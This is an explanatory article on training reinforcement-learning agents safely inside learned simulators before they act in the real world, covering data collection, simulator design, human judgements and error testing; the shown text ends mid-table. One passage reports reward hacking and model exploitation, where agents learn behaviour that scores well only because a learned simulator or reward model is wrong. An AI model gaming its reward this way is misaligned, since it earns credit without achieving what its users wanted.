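# Learning rewards and behaviour safely inside a learned simulator, then acting in the real world

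## The problem and the procedure in outline

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a score for the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that scored higher. Because the agent makes errors as it learns, the method is hard to use with machines that can break things or injure people. Since 2019, several groups have tried to confine these errors to a simulator. They train a neural network on recordings of real experience until it can predict what follows an action, then use it as the simulator. People watch and judge behaviour generated in this simulator, including dangerous behaviour, and a second network learns to predict their judgements. The agent acts in the real environment only after these steps.

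*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method as ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation". *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested it in 3D environments with human contractors. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) introduced the newest version, DROPJ.

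### Falling in order to learn about falling

Suppose a wheeled robot with a camera has to collect objects scattered on a raised platform that has no railing. If it drives over the edge, it breaks.

The *state* is the whole situation at one moment, including the robot's position and speed and the locations of objects. The robot usually gets only an observation of the state, here a camera picture. An *action* is a command to the wheels, and a *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions. A *reward function* gives each state and action a number, say +1 for collecting an object and −1 for a fall. The sum of these numbers over a trajectory is its *return*. The robot chooses its actions using a *policy*, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions.

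*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) sets out the same elements in symbols. The environment draws the next state sₜ₊₁ from a distribution p(· | sₜ, aₜ), which depends on the current state sₜ and action aₜ. The policy π draws the action. The learner searches for the π with the highest expected return, E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)], where r is the reward function. A trial-and-error learner is not given p at the start, and its only information about r comes from the rewards it collects.

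Until the robot has gone over the edge, its rewards don't distinguish the last safe position from the first unsafe one. Rahtz and colleagues write that an agent of this kind has to drive a car off a cliff to learn not to. In an example from Kazantzidis and colleagues, a self-driving car has to bump into a post. One accident is rarely enough for the agent to learn. Rahtz and colleagues built a 3D game that closely resembles the robot on its platform, and even in the best case, a standard reinforcement learning agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on. When they raised the penalty for falling from −1 to −5 or −10, training no longer converged.

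Researchers call this the safe exploration problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes exploration as taking actions that look less than ideal on current information but help the agent learn about its environment. Common strategies pick an action at random or treat anything untried as promising, and neither has a mechanism for avoiding danger. A more sophisticated strategy, which follows one exploratory plan for longer, could do more harm than random actions if the plan is bad.

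The difficulty of the problem depends on what the designers know beforehand. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019), a plain-language account of ReQueST, addresses the hardest version, in which the agent knows neither how its environment works nor where the *unsafe states* are. These are situations that the user wants the agent never to enter, and the agent can learn about them only from a person's feedback. Each real visit to an unsafe state is a *violation*, regardless of who is controlling the agent.

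### Two usual answers that may be unavailable

A robot could practise in a hand-programmed simulator. Such a simulator is easy to build for a box on wheels on a flat surface, but harder when the task involves soft objects, friction, other vehicles or people. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), who train robot arms in *WoVR+*, still consider it highly challenging to match hand-built simulators to real dynamics. Zhu notes that real environments may offer neither an accurate simulator nor trials that are easy to run and reset. Kazantzidis and colleagues therefore take as one of their starting assumptions that there is no simulator from which to sample experience freely.

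The other common answer is to write safety rules in code. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a robot helicopter with a built-in manoeuvre that overrides the learned policy and gains height whenever the helicopter gets too close to the ground. Such rules work well when few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance. For an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation, the list of possible failures may be too long to write down. Even a short list can be hard to turn into code. A person can easily understand "keep 20 centimetres from the edge", but the robot receives only pixels, so somebody would have to write a program that finds the edge in them.

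Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning assumes one of these things. Rahtz and colleagues list methods that require advance knowledge of all unsafe states, a coded constraint, a policy already known to be safe, or a separate system that can tell whether an action is safe. Kazantzidis and colleagues point out that the many methods that treat safety as a constraint on learning also assume a well-defined reward function.

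Human judgement can replace the coded rule, since most people can see that a robot is about to roll off a platform, but it does not solve the problem by itself. In earlier methods of learning from feedback, people judged what the agent had actually done, so, as Leike and Reddy observe, the agent had to visit an unsafe state before anybody could object to it. A supervisor could instead block bad actions during training, but an exploring agent may try too many things, or act too fast, for a person to check. In a learned simulator, a person can see the robot fall without a real robot being broken. Rahtz and colleagues still assume that a human can recognise when a trajectory contains an unsafe state or is heading towards one.

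### The procedure

With the robot on the platform, the steps are these.

1. *Record.* A person drives the robot around by remote control while it stores its camera pictures and the commands it received. The recordings need no rewards. This step takes place in the real environment, and a careless driver can cause a real fall.
2. *Learn the simulator.* A neural network trains on the recordings to predict the next picture from the earlier ones and the command. Once it does this well enough, it can take its own prediction as the next input and carry on, which yields a whole *imagined trajectory* from a starting picture and a list of commands.
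3. *Imagine and judge.* Software or a person steers the robot through the learned simulator, over the edge as well as away from it. People watch the resulting clips and say how good or bad they are.
4. *Fit the reward model.* A second network, the *reward model*, trains on these judgements until it can score states and actions that nobody has judged.
5. *Plan or train.* With both networks in place, a computer can try out behaviour without moving a wheel. Under *model predictive control* (MPC) it imagines many action sequences from the robot's present position, adds up the predicted rewards of each, and picks the best. The alternative is to train a policy in the learned simulator by ordinary trial and error, where falls cost nothing.
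6. *Deploy.* The robot acts on the real platform. Under MPC it carries out only the beginning of the chosen sequence, looks again, and plans afresh, so the fifth and sixth steps run together.

In this outline, a human driver makes recordings in the real environment in the first step, and the agent acts there only in the last. Violations during training can therefore come only from the people making the recordings, as they did in the experiments of Rahtz and colleagues. Some recent robot work also returns to the real environment between these steps. WoVR, the predecessor of WoVR+, makes its initial recordings by running a partly trained policy on the robot instead of having a person drive. After some training in the learned simulator, it runs the improved policy on the robot, collects a limited number of new trajectories, and updates the simulator with them. This makes the simulator more accurate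 where the policy now operates, but it also means that a partly trained agent acts in the real world.

The third and fourth steps may be repeated in a loop. ReQueST uses the current reward model to search for the imagined trajectories most worth asking the user about, and continues until the user is satisfied. Rahtz and colleagues run both steps twice. Kazantzidis and colleagues run them once, with a person playing in the learned simulator for a few minutes to produce the clips.

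All three groups tested the procedure in software, so the "real environment" in their experiments is a game or a toy task. It counts as real because the agent finally acts in it and the learned simulator only imitates it. Kazantzidis and colleagues treat their game recordings as a stand-in for recordings one could collect by steering a physical robot under an overhead camera.

| Work | "Real" environment | Source of the recordings | Source of the judgements |
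|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | A 2D navigation task; the video game Car Racing | Random exploration, possibly unsafe | A simulated user who labels behaviour with rewards |
| Rahtz and colleagues | A 3D first-person game about collecting apples | 20 contractors, about 160 hours in all | Contractors who draw a curve of rewards for each clip |
| Kazantzidis and colleagues | Car Racing, and a harder version with potholes and other cars | Earlier episodes of the game | Users who choose between two clips and give a reason |

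### Two networks and two kinds of error

The learned simulator models the *dynamics*, meaning what follows what, but not whether an outcome is good or bad. It represents a fall only as the sequence of pictures that comes after a certain command in a certain place. The reward model represents the user's judgements of what is good or bad, but cannot predict what will happen next. In the 3D game, the simulator was trained on about 160 hours of human driving, and the reward model on 10 hours of human judgement.

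Each can be wrong in its own way. Write r for the reward that the user would really give and r̂ for the reward model, sₜ for the states that actually follow from a list of actions and ŝₜ for those that the simulator predicts. A little algebra splits the gap between the predicted and the actual return in two:

Σ r̂(ŝₜ, aₜ) − Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) = Σ [r̂(ŝₜ, aₜ) − r(ŝₜ, aₜ)] + Σ [r(ŝₜ, aₜ) − r(sₜ, aₜ)]

The first sum on the right is the error of the reward model. For example, the simulator might correctly show the robot with one wheel over the edge, but the reward model scores the clip as harmless because nobody has judged one like it. The second sum is the error of the simulator. It might show the robot stopping at the edge when the real robot would slide over, so the reward model gives a sensible score to something that will not happen. More judgements can reduce the first error but not the second,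 which requires better recordings or a better network.

The second sum also shows why a simulator need not be accurate in every detail. If it gets the colour of the floor wrong, the reward stays the same and the sum is zero. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly defines model error by its effect on planning rather than by how well the model fits the data. In *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), a learned simulator of a shooting game could not keep the number of monsters right, but a policy trained in it still did well in the actual game.

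Both errors do more harm because planning selects for them. A planner picks the action sequence with the highest *predicted* return, and a sequence can rank first because it is good or because one of the networks overrates it. Training a policy has the same effect, over many more attempts. In Ha and Schmidhuber's early runs, the agent learned to move so that fireballs in the simulator went out or never formed, which does not work in the actual game. *Model exploitation* is behaviour that scores well only because the simulator is wrong. *Reward hacking* is the wider term for behaviour that earns high predicted reward without achieving what the user wanted. Zhou and colleagues describe how a simulator error can pass through the reward model unnoticed. The simulator produces a plausible but physically wrong video that appears to show the task completed, and the policy receives credit for a success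 that the real robot could not repeat.

### Where the method comes from

The approach builds on two earlier ideas, simulated exploration and simulators learned from pixels. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists "simulated exploration" among several routes to safe exploration, because the more an agent explores in simulation, the fewer chances it has to cause a catastrophe. It adds that some exploration in the real world would probably always be necessary, because no simulator captures complex situations perfectly. Networks that predict an agent's surroundings go back at least to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1990, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* credits Ha and Schmidhuber with the first version that worked at scale on images. They trained a policy entirely inside the learned simulator, with the time it stayed alive as its reward. The policy then survived for about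 1,100 time steps in the actual game, where 750 counted as a solution. ReQueST replaced such ready-made rewards with human answers to "what if?" questions about imagined behaviour. MoP-RL, described in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023), came between the 3D version of 2022 and DROPJ. It generates pairs of clips for comparison from a learned simulator and leaves safety-critical settings to future work.

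A second line of research has applied learned simulators to physical robots. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes LUMOS, a system that practises skills in a learned simulator and transfers them to a real robot without further tuning. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes policies trained from scratch inside learned simulators, one of which was trained on only four hours of data from a robot arm playing with a T-shaped block. Zhou and colleagues start with policies that already imitate human demonstrations and improve them in simulation, which raised average success on six real-robot tasks by 16.7%. On a longer task, packing a phone in four stages, success rose from 30% to 75%. This training is meant to save robot time. Its success rates are good evidence that behaviour can survive the move from a learned simulator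 to the real world, but they don't measure how often accidents happen.

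## Collecting real experience without causing the accidents

The recordings that train the simulator need *coverage*, meaning they should contain most of the situations that will matter later, including dangerous ones. But safety requires people to avoid those. If a driver always keeps the robot in the middle of the platform, it won't fall off, but the simulator will have no examples of what happens at the edge.

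When a neural network predicts a situation missing from its training data, it still produces pictures, with no sign that they are unreliable, and they tend to look like the ones it trained on. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a simulated car that has to avoid two zones. The training recordings never showed the car entering one of them. When the car drove into that zone inside the learned simulator, the next pictures showed it in a safe spot somewhere else. A person judging that clip would see the car enter a hazard and come out unharmed.

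Careful driving can leave a gap in the recordings even if the drivers do approach the edge. If every driver who gets there turns away, the recordings fit two simulators equally well: one in which the robot turns because of the command, and one in which a robot near an edge turns whatever the command is. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove a simplified version of this in *World Models Dream of Success*. Let x be the situation, a the action and f(x, a) a prediction of whether the action will succeed. If the recordings contain only one action for each situation, a = π(x), then h(x) = f(x, π(x)) has exactly the same error on them as f, even though h ignores the action. The proof doesn't show what a particular network will learn from the recordings, but it does mean that good recordings need different actions in similar situations, as well as many situations.

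### Random driving, paid drivers and recorded games

ReQueST explores at random to keep the experiments simple, but this exploration can itself visit unsafe states. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* defends it on the grounds that the simulator contains no rewards, so researchers can reuse it to learn reward models for any number of later tasks with the same dynamics. If random exploration causes 1,000 falls, say, and the simulator is then used for 100 tasks, that is ten falls per task. This is reasonable for a cheap robot, but the argument is weak when even one accident is unacceptable.

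Random actions also rarely reach distant hazards. In the 2D navigation task, the agent started in the lower left corner and rarely wandered into the trap in the upper right. This didn't affect the simulator, because the researchers had written its dynamics by hand, computing the next position as the current position plus the velocity, with some random noise. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state in this task without visiting any, but because the simulator needed no recordings, the result is not evidence that recordings can be both safe and sufficient. In Car Racing, by contrast, the simulator learned its dynamics from random driving.

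Rahtz and colleagues instead paid contractors to collect the experience, which came to about 15,000 trajectories, or roughly 10 million frames. A full trajectory has 900 steps and lasts about 15 seconds, so the 160 hours of paid work produced about 46 hours of play. The contractors did not have to be good at the task, because the simulator learns how the environment responds, not how to collect apples. But it needs more data than a policy that only imitates people, because it has to cover the whole environment.

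Rahtz and colleagues told contractors to visit as many places as possible, including the edges, and to look at everything from many angles and distances. They asked them to drive straight in some recordings and mostly turn in others, to eat the apples only some of the time, and to take great care not to fall off. Some contractors fell anyway, and the researchers admit that they didn't try very hard to prevent it. They suggest paying contractors to be more careful, or recording people doing tasks they already do, which would cause no additional accidents.

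Keyboards would also have limited the range of speeds in the data, because a key is either up or down while the game accepts any speed in a continuous range. The software that later searches for informative clips uses that whole range, so the game varied the size of each movement at random. Contractors were warned in the instructions that the controls would feel jerky.

In *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, the conference paper on DROPJ, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues assume that a set of past recordings already exists and that it includes accidents or controlled unsafe behaviour. To imitate such a set, they played 600 episodes of Car Racing, mostly exploring safely but sometimes driving badly on purpose. Their count of zero unsafe states during training excludes these episodes. They stopped at 600 because the learned simulator's error on held-out recordings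 had almost stopped falling. With only 25 episodes, the simulator was poor at turns, but the agent still kept to the road surprisingly well. With 10, planning failed. So few episodes were probably enough largely because the game shows one kind of track from above.

### Checking what the recordings contain

Driving around a virtual platform for hours is dull, and the quality of the contractors' work was mixed. Some spent whole trajectories nearly idle or moving in a straight line. Rahtz and colleagues describe three checks that helped them catch this:

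- They arranged videos of the trajectories in a grid and watched them at high speed.
- They plotted histograms of the number of steps without any action, the number of times the action changed, and the number of distinct actions in each trajectory. An idle trajectory has many empty steps and few changes.
- They checked coverage by looking at how the game's true rewards were distributed, which reveals, for example, whether enough trajectories show somebody eating an apple.

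The coverage check relies on rewards, which the method is supposed to do without because a real platform does not provide them. For real environments, Rahtz and colleagues propose training classifiers on part of the data to recognise various situations, then counting how often each situation occurs in the whole set. This should work for common events, but a classifier for a rare hazard such as a fall needs examples of that hazard, which brings back the original difficulty of collecting them safely.

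They also measured how the amount of data affects the simulator, using 19 datasets of up to 100,000 trajectories. The prediction error fell smoothly as the dataset grew, roughly following a power law, and appeared to level off near the top of the range. These trajectories came from random actions instead of contractors. The error is also averaged over all kinds of frames, so a simulator could improve a great deal on this measure and still be wrong about the few frames that show a fall.

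### Hazards that the recordings barely show

A simulator may not need to show the accident. If drivers often come close to the edge, the recordings contain many *near-unsafe* states, and people can mark a clip as bad before the robot goes over. Contractors in the 3D game gave the lowest possible score as soon as the agent came too close. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every trajectory with a violation and repeated the training, the agent's safety did not change significantly. Kazantzidis and colleagues recommend the same approach for catastrophic hazards. For a car, being near a cliff would count as the unsafe state, which a driver can record under controlled conditions. The drawback is that the agent also learns to avoid a strip of usable ground.

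Some hazards have no such margin. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The cup is safe until the gripper opens, and a moment later it can't be saved. An agent might avoid dropping it by keeping to behaviour that people have scored highly, such as carrying the cup with the gripper closed. But this would not be enough when the hazard lies between the agent and its goal. In another version of their game, red blocks that the agent must not touch stand on the way to the apples, so it has to learn specifically to avoid them.

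Researchers can also stage failures at low stakes. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest letting a vehicle come gently to a stop against foam barriers, and Rahtz and colleagues suggest dropping plastic cups in the hope that the simulator will generalise to porcelain. A plastic cup can show how a cup leaves the gripper and falls, but not how porcelain breaks. That may be enough to teach a robot to keep hold of cups. Neither group tested the idea, and the evidence from robot arms is mixed. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, trained a simulator partly on failed grasps, which reduced its error by 35% when predicting the motion of objects absent from that training. However, Xu and colleagues found little sign that training on failures with a cup helped a simulator predict failures with a cube.

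Neither approach works for helicopter aerobatics. According to Rahtz and colleagues, the air behaves so differently during these manoeuvres that a simulator could not learn about them from ordinary exploratory flying, so someone would have to fly the manoeuvres to collect the data. Few people can, so the work can't be shared among twenty contractors, and a foam barrier can't protect a helicopter. Kazantzidis and colleagues doubt that anyone outside large industrial laboratories could gather enough recordings and find enough qualified users for helicopter flying.

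Rahtz and colleagues hoped that pretraining might reduce the need for such data. A huge collection of videos shows many things falling, slipping and breaking, so a network pretrained on it might need only a few local recordings. By 2026 such networks existed for robots, but they do badly at predicting failures. Zhao and colleagues tested five of them on simulated grasps, many of which failed because the gripper was out of place or closed at the wrong time, and compared them with a baseline that repeats the first frame, as if nothing moved. The best network had only 10.4% less error than this baseline in predicting how the object moved, and two networks were worse than it. *World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cosmos-Predict 2, a pretrained video model, frequently shows a successful grasp when the gripper has narrowly missed.

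The likely cause is the training data. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) notes that robot datasets consist overwhelmingly of successes, because people collected them for robots to imitate. Training on more successes does not fix the problem. Xu and colleagues adapted a pretrained simulator to their robot arm using only successful demonstrations, then gave it 71 action sequences that had failed on the real arm. For 65 of them, the simulator predicted an outcome closer to a recorded success than to the recorded failure.

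### How much failure data, and of what kind

The repair can require fairly little real data. Xu and colleagues took successful demonstrations of moving a cup, altered the actions partway through (releasing the cup too early, for instance), and ran the altered versions on the robot arm. They trained the simulator on 90 of the resulting failures and 55 successes. In two tests with 30 failing sequences in all, 10 of its predictions looked like successes, compared with 27 for a simulator trained only on successes. Liu and colleagues used roughly 50 successes and 50 failures per task, but only after training on 35,000 recordings from a hand-built simulator. They chose failures in which the robot almost succeeds, because these are hard to tell from successes and trained policies often make them.

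The kind of failure matters as well as the number. On a simulated benchmark, Xu and colleagues compared training the simulator on 140 altered demonstrations that failed with training it on 140 failures by a trained policy. They measured how much higher the simulator scored successful actions than failing ones. The gap was 0.124 with the altered demonstrations, 0.014 with the policy's failures, and 0.003 with neither. An altered demonstration begins exactly like the successful one, so the training data include two actions in the same situation that lead to different outcomes. This fits the argument about h(x) above, but it may not be the whole explanation, because the two sets also differed in the type and timing of the failures.

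Failures cannot simply replace successes in the training data. Zhao and colleagues compared training on successful grasps alone with training on half successes and half failures where the gripper closed without securing the object. The mixture reduced prediction error on such failures by 18% but made predictions for firmly held objects slightly worse.

In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) let the robot make the recordings. One network uses a view of the tabletop to propose tasks, such as stacking or pushing an object, and a policy attempts them, often clumsily. The table compares simulators trained on these recordings with simulators trained on human ones. The numbers measure the visual difference between predicted and actual pictures, so lower is better.

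| Recordings | Successful grasps | Missed grasps | Slips | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations, 6 hours | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Human play, 6 hours | 0.086 | 0.071 | 0.088 | 0.080 |
| Robot play, 6 hours | 0.082 | 0.066 | 0.078 | 0.074 |
| Robot play, 30 hours | 0.071 | 0.064 | 0.072 | 0.076 |

With six hours of data, the source of the data hardly affects predictions of successful grasps but clearly affects predictions of failures. Five times as much robot play improves predictions of most events, but not of collisions. *PlayPolicy* (2026) also reports steady improvement as the robot's own play grows from half an hour to five hours.

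This is a more purposeful form of random exploration, and it is acceptable because a fumbled grasp on a table does little harm. Yin and colleagues restrict how far each joint can move, and when an object drifts towards the limit of the robot's reach, the system has the robot bring it back. These precautions let the robot play unattended overnight. They allow many small failures but rule out large ones, so the recordings contain no examples of large failures.

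Where real failures are too expensive, researchers can make artificial ones. *WorldGuide* (2026) takes some from a hand-built simulator with noisy controls and misplaced objects, and others from half-trained versions of the policy. Zhao and colleagues generated about 62,000 trajectories in a hand-built simulator, more than 13,000 of them involving failures. Training on these also made predictions of real failure videos somewhat more accurate. A generic simulator can teach a network how objects slip and topple, even if nobody has built an accurate simulator of the robot's workplace. *FailureGen* (2026) transfers the motion from a recorded failure into a new scene and has a learned simulator generate the video, so one real accident yields many examples. Because these videos can repeat the learned simulator's mistakes, the method labels and filters them.

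The recordings will still miss some hazards. In the block-stacking game Jenga, for example, a tower can collapse in far more ways than anyone will record. Seo and colleagues therefore treat unfamiliar situations as dangerous. They train several networks to predict the same next step and count the step as unsafe if the predictions disagree by more than a threshold, which they choose using held-out recordings. A robot with this safeguard can avoid hazards missing from the recordings, but it will also avoid harmless places that nobody recorded.

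## Building the learned simulator and testing whether it is good enough

A network must learn from the recordings which picture follows a given picture and command. Zhu distinguishes passive models, which predict how a scene will continue on its own, from action-conditioned models, which predict how it responds to a command. The procedure needs an action-conditioned model because people and planners must be able to steer it. Zhu also distinguishes between models that predict pictures directly and models that predict a *latent state*, a short list of numbers that summarises the picture. Working with the latent state takes less computation.

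### Compress, remember, predict, decode

Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 design is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows the steps clearly. It works as follows for Car Racing.

1. *Compress.* An encoder network turns each frame into a latent state z of 32 numbers, and a decoder network redraws the frame from them. The two form a variational autoencoder. They train together, by reducing the difference between the original frame and the redrawn one.
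2. *Remember.* A single frame doesn't show how fast the car is going. A recurrent network therefore keeps a second list of numbers, h, and updates it at every step using the latest latent state and action.
3. *Predict.* From this memory, the network outputs a probability distribution over the next latent state, p(zₜ₊₁ | aₜ, zₜ, hₜ), and the simulator draws one sample from it. The distribution is a mixture of several bell curves, since the same situation can continue in more than one way. A setting called the temperature makes the draw more or less random.
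4. *Decode.* The decoder turns the sampled latent state into a picture.

To continue, the simulator uses the sampled state in place of one from a real frame and returns to the second step. A person needs the decoded pictures, but software may not. DROPJ's reward model takes z and h directly as input, whereas the reward model of Rahtz and colleagues takes the decoded pictures.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained the parts separately on 10,000 episodes of random driving, and each took less than an hour on one graphics processor (GPU). The autoencoder had about 4.3 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the predictor about 420,000. Kazantzidis and colleagues still used this design in 2026 because their research was about the later steps of the procedure. For their harder version of Car Racing, training took 42 hours on a computing cluster.

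Simulating a first-person 3D game requires more memory. When the agent turns away from an apple, the apple leaves the picture, and the simulator has to draw it in the right place when the agent turns back. Rahtz and colleagues used a network with 50 million parameters. One recurrent part summarises all the real frames so far in a latent state. A second recurrent part moves this state forward in time using only the commands, and a decoder with 28 million parameters draws each new state as a picture of 96 by 72 pixels.

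Even this network cannot place objects it has never been shown. In the version of the game with red blocks, the agent always starts where the blocks are likely to be in view, because otherwise the simulator draws them in arbitrary places.

### Why one accurate step is not enough

The game runs at about 60 steps per second, so consecutive frames look almost the same. A network that copied the last frame would predict the next one with little error, but nothing would move in its imagined trajectories.

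Small errors also build up, because each prediction becomes the input to the next. Let eₙ be the distance between the predicted and the true state after n steps, and ε the largest error the simulator makes in a single step. Let L describe how the real dynamics treat a small difference between two states: they shrink it if L is below 1 and stretch it if L is above 1. Then

eₙ₊₁ ≤ L·eₙ + ε, and therefore eₙ ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

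After 150 steps, this bound is about 48ε for L = 0.98, 150ε for L = 1 and 925ε for L = 1.02. Differences grow quickly near hazards, so a simulator can be least reliable where accuracy matters most for safety. Two robots a centimetre apart in the middle of a platform will still be about a centimetre apart a moment later, but at the edge one may fall while the other stays on.

The bound is also optimistic in assuming that ε stays constant. The recordings contain no slightly wrong pictures, so when the network receives one as input, its next error may be larger.

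Rahtz and colleagues dealt with this by training the simulator on long predictions. They picked six random moments in a recorded trajectory. The simulator predicted 150 steps from each, about two and a half seconds, using the recorded commands but no further frames. It decoded only ten of these steps, chosen at random, to save memory. The loss was the squared difference between the decoded pixels and the real ones. Errors that appear only after many steps therefore counted in training. Each simulator trained for about two weeks on eight GPUs.

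The simulators could still show a recognisable scene after 300 recorded commands, and they showed the gate opening when the agent stepped on its switch. But apples appeared and disappeared as the agent moved, and some long predictions became a jumble of colours. These errors made the clips harder for people to judge.

The squared-error loss may be part of the reason, although Rahtz and colleagues don't say so. If an apple is equally likely to be in either of two places, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of the two pictures, with a half-transparent apple in each place. A distant apple also covers so few pixels that leaving it out barely changes the loss.

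The power-law improvement from adding more recordings seemed to level off near 100,000 trajectories, and even the simulator trained on that many still had shimmering apples and dissolving scenes. Rahtz and colleagues concluded that the architecture was probably the bottleneck. All the networks in this comparison used the same settings, so larger or different networks may not show the same plateau.

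### Simulators built from video generators

By 2025 and 2026, robotics researchers usually started with a large network that already generated realistic video and taught it to respond to commands. WoVR+, from Zhou and colleagues, builds on Wan2.2, a video generator with 5 billion parameters, a hundred times as many as the simulator of Rahtz and colleagues.

It learns to remove noise. Let z₀ be the compressed version of a recorded video and η random noise of the same size. Training mixes the two, z_τ = (1 − τ)z₀ + τη, with τ between 0 and 1. The network v receives the mixture, the earlier frames c and the commands g, and learns to predict the direction from the clean video to the noise:

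loss = E‖v(z_τ, τ | c, g) − (η − z₀)‖².

To generate a video, WoVR+ starts with pure noise and follows the predicted direction backwards in five steps. Different noise can lead to different videos, so the network can represent several possible futures without averaging them into a blur.

WoVR+ gives the network the robot's commands as pictures. If the commands were a list of joint angles, the network would have to work out where the arm appears in each camera's view, which geometry can calculate exactly. WoVR+ does this calculation and draws a circle at the position of each gripper. The circle is larger when the gripper is closer to the camera, its colour shows how far the gripper is open, and three short lines show the gripper's orientation. Since the robot's wrist cameras move with its arms, a second input describes where each camera is and which way it points.

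The robot's policy also needs the joint positions as input. WoVR+ assumes that every joint reaches its commanded position, rather than learning to predict the positions. Over 200 steps of tasks absent from the training data, this assumption was more accurate than three learned alternatives. However, it would fail if an obstacle blocked the arm.

Each time it runs, WoVR+ takes in five frames and predicts the next eight. The five are the first frame and the frames at times t − 12, t − 8, t − 4 and t. After a while, the recent frames are all predictions and may have drifted, but the first is always a real picture. This *anchor* records the objects in the scene and their original positions, except for anything hidden at the start.

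Two changes to the training prepare the network for its own mistakes and for movements of different sizes. The first blurs the area around a gripper in some input frames, but never in the anchor, so that the network learns to continue from imperfect pictures. The second varies the time between frames, which trains the network on both small and large movements without new recordings. The table gives the visual difference between predicted and real pictures, measured by LPIPS, where lower is better.

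| Training of WoVR+ | Head camera | Wrist cameras |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three additions | 0.180 | 0.233 |
| Anchor and spaced-out recent frames | 0.162 | 0.226 |
| Blurred input frames | 0.172 | 0.229 |
| Varied time between frames | 0.147 | 0.206 |
| All three | 0.148 | 0.204 |

Varying the time between frames helped most, and for the head camera it did as well alone as all three together.

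Errors still accumulate. Zhou and colleagues ran several simulators for 200 frames on 20 recordings kept out of training. All of the simulators became steadily less accurate, although WoVR+ remained the most accurate overall. For the phone-packing task, which takes about 700 steps, they replayed recorded commands in the simulator from the beginning, and by the final stage objects had drifted or disappeared. Simulations from the beginning also increasingly overestimated how often the robot would complete the later stages. Starting each stage from recorded frames kept the estimates closer to the real completion rates. Long simulations are therefore best avoided where the recordings offer a later starting point.

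### Testing with held-out recordings, by hand and with unusual actions

The simplest test uses recordings that the network has not trained on. Researchers give the simulator the first frame and the recorded commands, then compare the frames it generates with the real ones. Rahtz and colleagues did this by calculating the loss and watching the videos. The loss was roughly 30 on held-out recordings and 15 on the training data, so the networks had partly fitted details that did not carry over to new trajectories.

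Held-out recordings come from the same drivers as the training data, so they don't show anything those drivers never did. Rahtz and colleagues therefore also steered the simulator by keyboard from a held-out frame, which let them try specific actions, such as walking off the edge backwards. They found the two tests together good enough to assess a simulator with confidence. In DROPJ, a person already steers the simulator to produce the clips to be judged, using the arrow keys as in the game itself, and would probably notice a serious fault.

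Steering by hand tests only what somebody thinks of trying, and there is no real recording to compare the result with. If the simulated robot stops just short of the edge, the person has to guess whether the real one would have stopped too. Large video generators can also be slow. WoVR+ produces about nine frames per second, or 15 in a version that removes the noise in a single step.

A more demanding test compares a learned simulator's predictions with the real outcomes of actions unlike those in the training data. Zhou and colleagues added random noise to a policy's choices to make it explore, then ran the resulting actions in both the learned simulators and RoboTwin, a hand-built simulator of two-armed robots that served as the real environment. The LPIPS error of WoVR+ for the head camera was 0.206, compared with 0.148 on held-out demonstrations. Part of this difference may come from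 the choice of scenes, because the error of a competing simulator, Ctrl-World, fell from 0.318 on the demonstrations to 0.264 on the exploratory actions. WoVR+ was still the most accurate on most measures.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, tested this more systematically. They put together 1,750 sequences of actions for 50 RoboTwin tasks, in five categories:

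- actions from an expert demonstration, in their original situation
- expert actions moved to a different starting situation
- expert actions with small changes
- actions chosen by a trained policy
- actions sampled broadly from everything the robot can do

RoboTwin replayed each sequence to show what really happens. A separate network, with an average position error of about 3 millimetres, then read the position and orientation of the grippers from the real and predicted videos, and the researchers compared the two paths. Predictions with faults such as an arm breaking up or disappearing counted as failures and received a fixed penalty.

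All six simulators trained only on expert demonstrations did worse on the other four categories. Path error grew by 1 to 3.5 centimetres, and the share of visibly broken videos rose by about 3 to 7 percentage points. Viewers can see when a video is broken, but in other cases the simulator produced a plausible movement that was not the commanded one, and nobody could have detected this without the replay.

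Training on a wider range of actions reduced the error of all six. For one of them, Motus, the error including penalties fell by almost half, from 0.071 to 0.037. This agrees with the earlier finding that recordings need to include different actions in similar situations.

The test requires an environment that can return to exactly the same starting situation, which is easy in software and very hard with physical objects. It also tracks only the grippers, so a simulator could pass it while showing a cup that stays on the table when the gripper grasps it and moves up.

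### Why realistic pictures can show the wrong consequences

A gripper that closes two millimetres too far to the left may miss an object completely. Pictures of the failed attempt differ from those of a successful one in only a few places, so a measure of average picture quality hardly distinguishes them. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) therefore correlates the success rates of several policies on the real robot with their success rates on the same tasks in the learned simulator. People judge whether each attempt succeeded.

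The table shows results for a real two-armed robot. FVD is a common measure of how much generated videos differ from real ones, and lower is better. AFFECT is the training method the paper introduces.

| Simulator | FVD | Correlation with real success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 396 | 0.399 |
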